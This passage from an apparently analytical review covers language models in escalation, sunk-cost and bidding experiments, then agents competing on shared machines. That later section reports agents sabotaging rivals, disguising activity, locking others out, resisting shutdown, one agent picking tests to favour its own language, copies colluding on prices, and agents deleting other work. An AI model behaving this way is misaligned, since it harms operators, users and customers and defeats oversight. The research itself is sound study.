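In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about a failing division. They escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when they were peers. If escalation means giving the failing division more than half the money, the model acting alone never escalated after its own choice had failed, so even the arrangement with one copy in charge produced a large increase.

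Barkett and colleagues conclude that deliberation between models may amplify errors instead of correcting them. Two copies of one model may, for example, agree with each other too readily. But the published numbers contain a mistake that bears on this result. The results table repeats 0.462 and 0.992 as the average shares of money that went to the Consumer Products division, which would imply an overall share of about 0.73, but the same table gives 0.487. Barkett and colleagues also state that about 68 escalations would be expected in each condition if hierarchy made no difference, but 68 is the expected number of trials *without* escalation. The difference between peers and a hierarchy may well be real, but it should be recomputed from the raw data before anyone relies on the 99.2%.

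These two agents were also partners deciding how to spend one budget. The nearest equivalent in a dollar auction would be a single bidder made up of several agents that discuss each raise before making it. The study doesn't show how two opposing bidders would affect each other.

### A manager with stock options

In the fourth study, Barkett and colleagues told the model to act as a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was declining while a competing one gained momentum. The vice president faced a divorce, a child's college fees, possible dismissal and damage to their reputation, and their stock options were tied to the failing division. When asked to allocate 50 million dollars, the model gave the failing division 69% on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

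The stock options are a serious flaw if the aim is to measure escalation of commitment. A manager whose options pay off only if the division recovers has a reason to fund it even if nobody has invested in it before. The model may have correctly worked out what the character stood to gain and acted on that conflict of interest. Barkett and colleagues used the same set of pressures in every trial, so the results cannot show which of them mattered. A simple test of the options' effect would be to tie them to the other division and leave the rest of the story unchanged.

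The model also seems to have given the same two answers for nearly all of the 2,000 responses. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%. If about three-quarters of the answers were 64.61% and nearly all the rest were 83.60%, the average would be almost exactly the reported 69%. The one prompt reliably led to heavy investment, but this is weak evidence about the effect of other prompts. All four studies also used a single model, which is now more than a year and a half old.

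### Steering small models towards emotions

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's internal activity directly, instead of using a persona, which tells the model what its character feels and relies on it to act accordingly. They recorded the internal activity of small language models reading short descriptions of events that people had labelled with an emotion, such as anger or fear. They used the differences in activity between emotions to calculate a direction for each emotion, then added that direction to the activity in the middle layers while the model made a choice.

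The choices came from several games, including more than 3,200 scenarios modelled on the dollar auction. Some retold episodes from the strategy games *Diplomacy* and *StarCraft II*, and others placed people in ordinary jobs. Lin and colleagues measured how far each choice moved, as a share of the available range, and how much of that movement went in the direction that research on people would predict.

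Across 23 models, steering moved choices in the dollar-auction scenarios by an average of 6% to 45% of the range, depending on the model. Net movement in the predicted direction ranged from −1.5% to 6.7%, with some models moving slightly the opposite way and only one exceeding 2.5%. The research predicts no particular change for certain emotions, which would hold these averages down, but net movement exceeded 30% for several models deciding whether to accept an offer in a bargaining game.

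Lin and colleagues also steered the models in random directions, which moved choices about as far, over all the games, as the emotional directions did. The results in the dollar-auction scenarios therefore look more like the effect of disturbing a small model than of making it angry or afraid. A separate check on the Qwen2.5 models, which steered one layer at a time and asked the model which emotion it felt, supports this reading. At a strength within the range of the main experiment, anger became the leading answer for 20 of the 88 layers tried, and fear for none. The main experiment steered many layers at once, which may have worked better.

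In 18 of the 23 models, steering moved choices further when the model was asked to reason step by step in writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that a small early effect can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

### Newer tests of sunk costs

Bose looked for a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by comparing its decisions about failing projects with and without a sentence about past investment. Such a sentence makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. For the model, the difference was zero in nine of twelve conditions and under 2 points in the others. Telling the model which effect was being studied made no difference, but doing the same in a conformity test raised the rate at which it copied a wrong answer from 0% to 83%.

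Bose's prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, so a model could answer correctly by repeating the prompt. A bidder in a dollar auction has to estimate the prospects for itself. Bose cites another study that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. But according to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when sunk costs were mentioned, even where expected values favoured stopping.

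In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave several models from 2026 a more demanding test. The agents had to answer questions about invented people and organisations, which they could do only by following a trail through four documents. Before each agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its record with ten search steps along a route that led nowhere or, for comparison, with an equally long series of neutral searches. These earlier steps did not use up any of the agent's 12 remaining actions, so an agent that considered only future steps had good reason to try another route.

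After the neutral record, eight of the nine models always reached the productive documents. After the dead end, seven of those eight reached them less often, while MiniMax M2.5 still always did. The rate fell by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8 for Sonnet 5, 15 for Opus 5 and 17.4 for GLM-5. For the ninth model, Qwen3-Next, it fell from 87% to 23.5%. Recent models thus persist somewhat with failed work, but the effect is modest in most of them.

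It is less certain whether this is a sunk-cost effect. The agents had given up nothing for the earlier steps, and they may have taken the record as a hint that the route was promising, or just continued the pattern. Xiao and Yu also described identical work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in any model. This result doesn't support Staw's explanation that people persist to justify their own choices. When Xiao and Yu arranged the search results so that agents reached the dead end by themselves, those that later reached an ordinary search usually changed course.

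Agents may also fail to act on a correct estimate. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents often kept consulting a source after judging its results useless. When the experimenters doubled the allowance from 8 actions to 16, agents that knew their allowance typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, and they made about twice as many calls to a failing source with no more success. A stopping rule enforced by the software did better than any model's own decisions. A bidding agent with the same weakness could know that its rival quits only 2% of the time and raise anyway, so giving it better figures would not be enough to stop it.

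## Language models in bidding games

Bidding games give a model a rival, whereas the investment tests gave it only a failing project. Researchers have tested language models in a dollar auction, a war of attrition, a sealed all-pay auction and a game much like the lottery contest. They report nothing close to the runaway bidding of Ferraz and Houf's most extreme pairs, but the rules and instructions often left little room for it.

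### Two GPT-3.5 agents and a dollar

In October 2023, Broadley and Huang ran 50 auctions between two agents built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT (*Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*). The agents took turns bidding for a dollar in 5-cent steps and could send each other messages before bidding.

Twenty of the 50 games never finished, mostly because the agents kept discussing the game without placing a bid, even after 30 messages. Of the 30 games that finished, the first player won 21 and the second won 9. In a long contest the two players would win about equally often, so the first player's lead suggests that many second players quit early, though 30 games are too few to be sure.

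Broadley and Huang write that, unlike humans, the agents rarely bid above a dollar. This differs from Shubik's stories of auctions at parties, but most of the pairs of people in Ferraz and Houf's study also stopped bidding below the prize's value. Thirty auctions between ordinary people might therefore also have produced few bids above a dollar. Broadley and Huang do not list the closing prices, so it is unclear how often the two agents together paid more than a dollar.

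The talking itself may have kept prices down. It takes 21 bids to get from 5 cents to $1.05. If a game stopped after 30 messages and half of them were conversation, the agents could make only 15 bids, which would reach 75 cents.

The instructions changed a good deal from one version of the experiment to the next, and the results changed with them.

| What the prompt told each agent to do | Games | Result |
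|---|---|---|
| Work out the gains and losses, then maximise gains and minimise losses | 4 | One closed at 30 cents; three never began because an agent declined to bid |
| Win, by collaborating, colluding or deceiving | 2 | Both closed at 25 cents |
| Win, perhaps by forming agreements or bluffing | 50 | 20 unfinished; bids rarely above a dollar in the rest |

The first two versions involved too few games to compare prices. The final prompt also contained conflicting cues. It made winning the agent's "primary objective", which should encourage higher bids, but it suggested that the agents come to an arrangement, and its sample message invited the other player to form a strategy.

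The agents took up that suggestion. Broadley and Huang read 11 of the conversations and found six attempts to split the winnings, of which two succeeded, three failed and one was inconclusive. In the others, agents proposed a maximum bid, offered a bribe not to bid, or agreed loosely to keep bids low or give everyone a fair chance. The agents had played independently when earlier prompts did not mention communication. The final experiment shows that GPT-3.5 could sometimes negotiate a way out when prompted to try, but not that it could find one unaided.

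Some informal chats before the main experiment, in which one of the researchers played the rival, show more about how the model bid. GPT-3.5 opened at 10 cents, kept raising until it had bid a dollar, and then stopped and lost the dollar. It did exactly the same when asked to play again. In a second chat, with clearer rules, it lost about a dollar three times, and telling it how much it had lost made little difference.

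Stopping at the value of the prize is a good rule in an ordinary auction, but it has no special merit in a dollar auction, where a further bid needs the same chance of winning to break even at every price. The model never bid above the prize's value in those games, so counting bids above a dollar would have shown no escalation, even though the model lost almost as much as it could have under that rule.

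### A war of attrition with falling costs

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, in a war of attrition. Two players decided in each round whether to continue or surrender. The prize was worth 5. The first round cost each player 2, and each later round cost half as much as the one before, so a player's total cost stayed below 4 however long the game lasted.

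No player could therefore pay more than the prize was worth. Together, the two players could still easily spend more than its value, since by the second round each had paid 60, for a total of 120. If neither had surrendered by round 30, both had to surrender and nobody got the prize.

Huh and Mohapatra told the players to aim for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that remains an equilibrium from every later point in the game, and let them exchange messages. Contests tended to end early even before the model had special training. But in a notable share of contests, both players surrendered at the same moment, often close to the forced end, so both paid and neither won.

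Equilibrium play can produce those double surrenders, so they are not necessarily failures of reasoning. A player who stays in wins 100 if the rival quits now, and otherwise pays for another round. Both players are indifferent between staying and quitting when each quits with the probability in the last column.

| Rounds paid for | Each player has paid | The next round costs | Equilibrium chance of quitting |
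|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 70 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 75 | 2.5 | 2.4% |

The cost of waiting soon becomes trivial, so a player who has not quit in the first few rounds has little reason to quit later. In this mixed equilibrium, each player holds out to the end about 69% of the time. Both do so in about 47% of contests, or about 24% if players may also quit before paying anything. Other equilibria, in which one player quits at the first chance, waste far less, but two identical agents need some way to agree on which of them will quit.

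Further training on the game gave the model a convention in which one player conceded and the other took the prize, and double surrenders disappeared. Huh and Mohapatra had rewarded the model for correct answers about the game and for choosing the actions that the target equilibrium prescribes. The result therefore shows that training can instil a convention, but it is not evidence of what an off-the-shelf agent would do.

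Huh and Mohapatra also removed parts of the agent to see which mattered. After each move, the full agent wrote an assessment of what had happened and how other choices might have turned out. Without this reflection, even the trained agents did about as badly as the untrained model. The same was true without the memory system, which stores short summaries of past games. That result is harder to interpret because they describe the memory as active only in repeated games, and this contest was played once. Contests also lasted longer when the cost of waiting varied at random.

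When a model's reply broke the required format, the program treated it as a decision to continue, so some of the apparent persistence in long contests came from formatting errors. Huh and Mohapatra acknowledge that this added to the double surrenders in the final round.

### Sealed bids from 25 models

Affonso (2026) collected the largest set of all-pay bids by language models, in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. He had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including a sealed all-pay auction. Pairs played the competitive games for 15 rounds and saw all earlier bids.

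Affonso concludes that the models behave much alike in competition, because every model scores between 0.28 and 0.38 on a competitiveness index. But the index covers four games: the all-pay auction, Colonel Blotto (in which players divide forces among battlefields) and two auctions in which only the winner pays. Two models with the same score could therefore behave quite differently in the all-pay auction, the only one of the four that matters here. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the all-pay bids separately.

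Three figures would settle the question: the share of bids above the prize's value, the average bid and the spread of bids. For a prize worth 100, any bid above 100 is a plain error, and the average should be about 50. The spread matters because the equilibrium bid is random. A model that bids 50 every time looks restrained, but a rival who notices can bid 51 and win every remaining round. Affonso's program calculated the average bid, its ratio to the prize's value and the spread for each trial, and he has released the round-by-round data, so anyone could compile all three figures.

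The study could not observe escalation between two frontier models because its nine strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed programs. Each faced every program once per game. The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another and against copies of themselves.

In games that reward cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. If this difference carries over to repeated contests, two models that bid alike in a single sealed auction could still differ in how easily they reach a truce.

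### Paying for a share

The Kelly mechanism divides a resource, such as network capacity, in proportion to users' bids, and everyone pays their bid. When each unit of the resource is worth the same to a user, the payoff is calculated the same way as the expected payoff in a lottery contest, but the user gets a certain share of the resource instead of a chance at all of it. Nobody wins or loses outright, which should weaken any tendency to bid higher out of a desire to win.

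Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro bid for a resource worth 2 units. In equilibrium, two bidders each spend 0.5, equivalent to 25 points for a prize of 100. When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they reached the equilibrium through repeated play. People spent more than the equilibrium amount in most of the lottery-contest experiments that Hörisch and Kirchkamp list. But the prompt also gave the agents the profit formula and told them to calculate, which made the task closer to an exercise than a contest. A fair comparison would give people the same instructions.

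A second prompt covered ten rounds and explained that lowering all bids by the same factor would reduce everyone's costs without changing their shares. It told the agent to signal by bidding well below equilibrium, match a rival that did the same, and punish one that did not. Bids then fell to 0.1 and 0.2, or 5 and 10 points on the 100-point scale.

The lower bidder was now making 28 points a round instead of 25, and it cited this increase in its written reasoning as a reason to stay at 5. But the most profitable bid against a rival bidding 10 was about 22, which would have earned 47. The agent gave up about 18 points that round to pursue a better arrangement later. That may have been a sound choice, since two agents bidding 5 earn 45 each, but the prompt had recommended it.

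When Yao and colleagues did not state the number of rounds, the agents behaved erratically, as if switching at random between playing for one round and playing for many. Groups of more than two agents also failed to reach the cooperative outcome when they could see only the total of all bids, although that total is enough for an agent to calculate its own profit.

### Bids above value in ordinary auctions

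Studies of ordinary auctions can at least show whether models generally tend to bid more than a prize is worth. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best plan is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to you. People commonly bid more, but Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, found that GPT-4 models tended to bid less than the prize was worth to them.

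Shah and colleagues found that language models, like people, overpay when a prize is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and five bidders estimate it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If each bids 10 below their estimate, the highest bidder wins at 110 and, in an auction where the winner pays the winning bid, loses 10. This happens because bidders don't allow for the fact that the winner's estimate was probably too high. The problem grew more serious with more bidders. A bidder in a war of attrition can make a similar mistake by forgetting that the rivals still in the contest are the stubborn ones.

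Small models that reason in writing before they answer show another weakness. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave them a value and a short menu of bids, each with its chance of winning. For example, with a value of 100, the menu might offer 50 with a 40% chance, 70 with 60% and 90 with 75%. The average profits are 20, 18 and 7.5, so the best bid is 50.

In auctions based on eBay, with reasoning limited to 768 tokens (pieces of words), the models lost 7% to 17% of the profit a calculator would have made because they gave wrong answers. For DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models, more than half of that loss came from choosing the highest bid available. Most of the loss arose after the value of the best option already appeared in the model's written reasoning, so the models had often done the calculation and then not used it. A program that compared each answer with the model's own figures,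 and substituted the calculator's bid where they disagreed, recovered 84% to 100% of the lost profit.

A losing bid costs nothing in these auctions. In an all-pay contest, bidders pay their bids whether they win or lose, so the same tendency towards the highest number would be more expensive. Nobody has shown that this tendency carries over to all-pay contests, or that larger models share it.

### Reasoning or recognition

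These results may mean that language models reason their way towards equilibrium and so escalate less than people do. The agents in the Kelly mechanism found the equilibrium when asked to maximise profit, and the GPT-4 models did not overbid where people do. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of models with people in strategic games. Models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, though few of the studies allow the sizes of these differences to be compared.

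Teo favours a different explanation: people deviate from equilibrium because they have limited capacity to calculate, while a model retrieves the worked solution from its training data instead of calculating. If so, the model's restraint depends on recognising the puzzle, and it would make errors of its own in an unfamiliar setting, where it would have no solution to retrieve.

When told to think step by step in Broadley and Huang's early chats, GPT-3.5 sometimes identified the game as a dollar auction and declined to play. Popular accounts usually recommend declining, but a player who expects the rival to stay out as well does better to open at 5 and take the prize.

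*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two broader results from the same year. Nie and colleagues replaced well-known games with randomly generated payoffs, and the models' performance fell sharply. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the equilibrium moved, and models kept playing the old equilibrium. Models that retrieved memorized answers would produce both results.

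Zhang and Sarkar's own experiment gives some support to the other side. They designed their games so that each extra step of reasoning about the rival leads to a different action. In their version of the all-pay auction, a bidder who expects the rival to bid 0 should bid 1, one who expects the rival to think of that should bid 2, and so on. They also invented a game in which five players in a circle each pick a number and earn a bonus for being exactly 3 below the neighbour on one side or exactly 7 above the neighbour on the other. The right answers are 20, 17, 14, 11 and then 18, so a model cannot get them by continuing to subtract 3.

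When told how many steps ahead the opponent was thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B generally reasoned to the correct depth, up to ten steps. When they made mistakes, they had usually miscounted the steps but chosen the best reply correctly. The models were therefore doing some calculation and not only retrieving remembered answers.

Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. A bidder in a dollar auction also has to infer its rival's depth, so a model could apply the 10% rule correctly and still wrongly estimate how likely its rival is to quit.

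Even if models retrieve their play from texts they have read, their behaviour in these contests is also harder to predict than Teo's account suggests. For the dollar auction, those texts include Shubik's stories of people paying several dollars, O'Neill's solution with an opening bid of 60 cents, and advice not to play. A model that recognised the game could escalate, bid 60 cents or refuse, and each choice would match something it had read. Models also don't always follow the textbook when it gives only one answer. In the last round of Affonso's cooperation games, where standard theory predicts no cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. In the tournament that *Not Yet* (2026) describes, people outperformed the models at Colonel Blotto, which is also a classic of game theory.

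### Experiments that could tell them apart

The two readings lead to the same prediction for a standard dollar auction described in standard terms, so more games of that kind won't help distinguish them. An experimenter has to change only the description or only the payoffs.

| Change | A bidder that reasons from the payoffs | A bidder that recognises the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the payoffs but describe two salvage crews burning fuel, with no mention of an auction | Bids as before | Bids differently |
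| Keep the rules but show a record of rivals who quit 20% of the time, or 2% | Raises against the first and concedes to the second | Treats both alike |
| Keep the name "dollar auction" but let the loser pay nothing | Bids up to about 100 | Refuses, or stops early |

In the first test, a new story can also change the model's goal. For example, an agent told that it leads a proud salvage crew may bid higher for the crew's honour. The prompt should therefore state the same goal, in points, with every story. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale.

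In the second test, the experimenter should also ask the model for an estimate of its rival before each raise, to learn whether it keeps bidding because it has misjudged the rival or for another reason. These written answers seem to be usable evidence. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compared models' stated bidding plans with their bids in four families of auction-like games. When a plan included an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). This does not prove that the plan caused the bid, since a model may write down a reason for a choice it made on other grounds.

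Teo proposes further tests. One is to describe the same game in at least five equivalent ways. He expects people's departures from equilibrium to stay about the same across the descriptions, and those of a model relying on retrieval to change. Another is to check whether earlier rounds affect later ones, which he expects in people but not in models. He would also use newly invented games, after searching public training data to confirm that it doesn't contain them.

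Teo expects the errors of models that reason at length before acting to depend on how much computing they may use, not on who the opponent is. Ferraz and Houf's opponent labels could be used to test whether the opponent matters. If a model's bids changed with the label, as people's did, limits on computing could not fully explain its errors.

None of this yet establishes whether models escalate less than people. In his May 2026 review, Teo found no published comparison of the two in an all-pay auction or a lottery contest, and none appears to have come out between then and early December. Shah and colleagues simulated all-pay auctions between models but ran none with human bidders, and Ferraz and Houf's programs were not language models.

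The obvious next step would be to replace those programs with a language model. The players would have to take turns, because people in that auction typically answered a bid in under a second and a model that writes out its reasoning takes much longer. Taking turns would also stop either side from raising while already ahead, which people often did. The existing human results would therefore no longer be a fair baseline, and the experiment would need new pairs of people playing by the same rules.

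## AI agents contesting shared computers

Experiments on shared computers show how AI agents act when nobody has told them they are competing. An agent may be halfway through a task before it finds another agent in the way, whereas a bidding game makes the rivalry clear from the start.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested what happens when three agents are told to rewrite the same Python program in different languages, basing the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. The agents were copies of one Claude model, and each worked from its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The program was on a fourth. One agent had to use Go, one Rust and one TypeScript. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

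Every model escalated. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They stopped rivals' programs, cut off rivals' access and disguised their own activity. Agents automated some of this sabotage, so it continued while they did something else.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened |
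|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to stop |
| Unsettled | The conflict was still going after four hours |

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many truces, across models, the agents apologised to one another in notes, removed their sabotage, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to decide.

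The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and joined a truce. Anthropic says these models often locked out their rivals before settling the conflict productively. An owner who checked the machine after four hours would have found an agreement in nearly every Mythos 5 run, but might still have lost work before then.

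Locking out the other agents after ten minutes may waste less effort than reaching a truce after two hours. One Mythos Preview agent used roughly this argument when it considered shutting out the other two. It recognised that this could harm real colleagues, but it also saw a risk of endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losing agents handed over the codebase, giving up their users' instructions to follow a rule the agents had negotiated among themselves. This avoided further conflict, but a user who had asked for a program in Go might reasonably have wanted to be consulted.

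It is unclear whether Mythos 5 is better at truces because it is more capable or because Anthropic trained it to cooperate. The three agents in each run were also copies of the same model, so the results don't show whether a Mythos 5 agent would reach a truce with an agent from another developer.

### How far this was a war of attrition

Each agent competed to have the finished program in its own language. As in a war of attrition, agents could quit, and all but one did in the runs that ended in passivity. Those runs resemble the asymmetric equilibria of that model, in which one side holds out and the others give way.

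The costs of fighting are harder to fit to the model. Fighting used computing time, forced agents to redo work and put the shared program at risk. The agents' operators would bear most of these costs, and nothing in the set-up gave an agent a clear reason to consider them.

Suppose the finished program is worth 100 points to the operator, and another ten minutes of fighting uses computing time worth 2 points. The operator would want the agent to continue only if the rivals had at least a 2% chance of giving way in those ten minutes. An agent whose only goal is to complete its task would continue for any chance above zero. Below 2%, the operator loses on average if the agent continues, but the agent may be following an instruction that didn't mention computing time.

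A war of attrition rewards patience, but here an agent could also win by removing a rival, so there was an advantage to acting first. When two agents can each lock the other out at any moment, an agent that waits for its rival to give up also gives that rival time to attack. Two agents that would both prefer to share might then attack to avoid being locked out first. The agents' early assumption that the others were hostile would make this more likely.

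For these reasons, the equilibrium figures for a war of attrition can't be used to judge these runs, and nobody measured what the agents were willing to give up.

### Incompatible orders and full privileges

One could object that Anthropic built the conflict in, because at most one of the three orders could succeed and the agents had enough control of the machine to shut one another out. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security executive Seemant Sehgal calls conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act.

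The design made some kind of clash very likely, but the objection doesn't explain why the conflict ended so differently across models. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 received the same kind of incompatible orders and had the same means of interfering, yet one mostly fought to the end and the other nearly always stopped.

A similar fight broke out without anyone planning it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, a fault sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same directory while they were working on mathematics problems. They had to share files, tools and a limit on requests to the model. Many of the agents shut down others in their directory and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Their tasks did not conflict, so incompatible orders can't explain the fight. Anthropic observed this only once, but the same model later reached a truce in 98% of its three-agent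 runs, which suggests that a good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 ordinary conflicts. Each agent received a task that needed something another program or person was already using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. In one example, an agent that needs space to install a package deletes a large file that another agent has just finished downloading. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25% to 61%, depending on the model and the software around it.

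The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in about 65% of runs. They deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the rest. Recognition may not have caused the interference, since an agent usually has to identify an obstacle before removing it. But the figures rule out the possibility that agents mostly interfered by accident. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful takeovers by only about 6 percentage points.

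Agents took over in 13.9% of cases when both tasks could run at once, only more slowly, and in about 54% when another program held a lock (a claim to exclusive use). This suggests that indivisible resources are more dangerous, although part of the gap may arise because it is harder to make a program fail by slowing it down.

*ClashBench* measures whether an agent will take a resource, but not whether it will keep escalating, because the existing program could not fight back. Xie and colleagues also gave the agents enough privileges to do damage, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen. Their results answer half of the objection, since agents took resources by force even when their orders were not contradictory. The other half is unanswered because none of these experiments repeated the same conflict with agents that lacked the power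 to interfere.

Groups can also do badly without sabotage. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose everyday tasks drew on a shared resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew.

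### A flooded queue

Anthropic's job-queue test involved no sabotage, but it was extremely wasteful, with about 20,500 requests for every accepted job in one run. This need not have been a mistake by any single agent. If the queue works like a lottery contest, and *n* identical contestants compete for a prize of 100 points, each spends

100(*n* − 1)/*n*²

in equilibrium. Ten agents would therefore spend 9 points each, or 90 in total. If a request cost an agent 0.0044 points, 90 points would buy about 20,500 requests. If it cost less, the equilibrium number would be even higher.

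An agent can repeat a request with a small program that takes almost no effort to run, so it has little reason to hold back. Most of the work falls on the shared system, which has to answer every request. The number of requests therefore shows how badly the queue performed, but is weak evidence of whether the agents misjudged their own interests. Anthropic gives these figures for only one run, so they may not be typical.

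### Copies that choose alike

Anthropic also found direct evidence that copies of one model make similar choices. It started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program.

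The same thing happened when agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner but both do badly if both betray. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean in a war of attrition. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time. Now suppose that two copies choose exactly the same limit 35% of the time and otherwise choose independently, with the equilibrium frequencies. They spend 200 points on average when their limits match and 100 when they don't. Their average total for a prize of 100 is then

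0.35 × 200 + 0.65 × 100 = 135.

Deciding when to quit is very different from choosing a name, and nobody has measured how closely copies agree on when to quit. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers. The calculation shows only that moderate matching would be wasteful.

Similarity can also help agents stop competing. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same goods, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This was bad for customers, but being able to predict a copy's behaviour could also help agents reach a truce on a shared machine. Whether copies fight more or less than unrelated agents probably depends on whether the first idea they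 all have is to attack or to share.

### Who pays in SCARCE

The bidding in SCARCE, a shared machine that Kumar and colleagues built in 2026, is easier to compare with an auction. Five agents each had 1,000 credits and 25 minutes for a task, and they did up to four tasks in a row. Each task was to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. An agent could do this only by running the original and observing the results, so time on the machine was valuable to all of them.

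Before each set of turns, each agent stated the place it wanted in the queue, how long it wanted to run and how many credits it would pay. No turn could exceed five minutes. The agents then argued their cases and voted on the order. They could also send private messages. Kumar and colleagues told them to give most weight to price, but no fixed rule turned the bids into a schedule.

An agent that got a turn paid its own bid when the turn began, whatever its place in the queue. An agent that got no turn, or sat out, kept its credits. SCARCE is therefore close to an all-pay contest for the earliest turn, but not for access to the machine. In one round that illustrates the contest for the earliest turn, three GLM-5.3 agents all asked for the first place and two minutes of running time.

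| Bid | Agreed place | Wait before running | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | First | None | 250 |
| 220 | Second | 2 minutes | 220 |
| 150 | Third | 4 minutes | 150 |

All three agents bid for first place, and under the agreed order all three would pay their bids. A bid close to zero might well have been enough for third place, so the last agent got little for its 150 credits. In another round, an Opus 5 agent explained the rule to a rival, saying that they had both bid 300 and would both pay that amount whatever place they got.

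Unlike a bidder in the dollar auction, an agent that stops bidding does not lose the credits it bid earlier for the same turn. The credits also have no use outside the auction, since they don't carry over to the next task and spending them doesn't reduce the computing available. Five agents that spend all their credits therefore waste much less than five agents that destroy one another's work.

### Late bidding wars

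Some newer models began by making arrangements with one another. Agents promised to return favours, took turns at the front or honoured an earlier promise when two bids tied. Kumar and colleagues found such favours in 19% of rounds with Opus 5 and 18% with GLM-5.3, but in none with GPT-5.6 Luna. When they removed GLM-5.3's memory of earlier rounds, the favours disappeared.

These arrangements weakened as the runs went on, and bids rose. The table shows the median winning bid in runs where agents could not change a bid after stating it.

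| Model | First quarter of the run | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 350 | 625 |
| Kimi-K3 | 300 | 875 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 750 | 1,000 |

By the end, a typical winning bid by GPT-5.6 Luna was as large as the standard budget for a whole task. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a bidding war. It differs from the escalation in a dollar auction because the agents were paying more for each new turn than for the last, rather than raising their bids to avoid losing what they had already bid for the same turn.

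The rise could have had causes other than rivalry. Credits lapse at the end of a task, so an agent that has learned this has good reason to spend more freely in later tasks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the reports agents received after each task may also explain part of the rise. These reports encouraged agents to drop any strategy that had not completed the task. No model completed a task in the first round, so cooperation would have looked like a failed strategy even if it had helped.

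In a separate comparison, GLM-5.3's average bid fell from the first task to the last when all five agents had equal budgets, and rose when one agent had a larger budget. Average and winning bids can move in different directions, but this result makes it hard to describe late escalation as a general tendency of the model.

### Bids near a deadline

An agent that is running out of time has reason to bid more for an early turn because it can't wait. Once too little time remains to do anything useful, however, a turn is worth nothing to the agent, so it has reason to bid less. Kumar and colleagues compared the average bids of GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines with those of agents that had more time.

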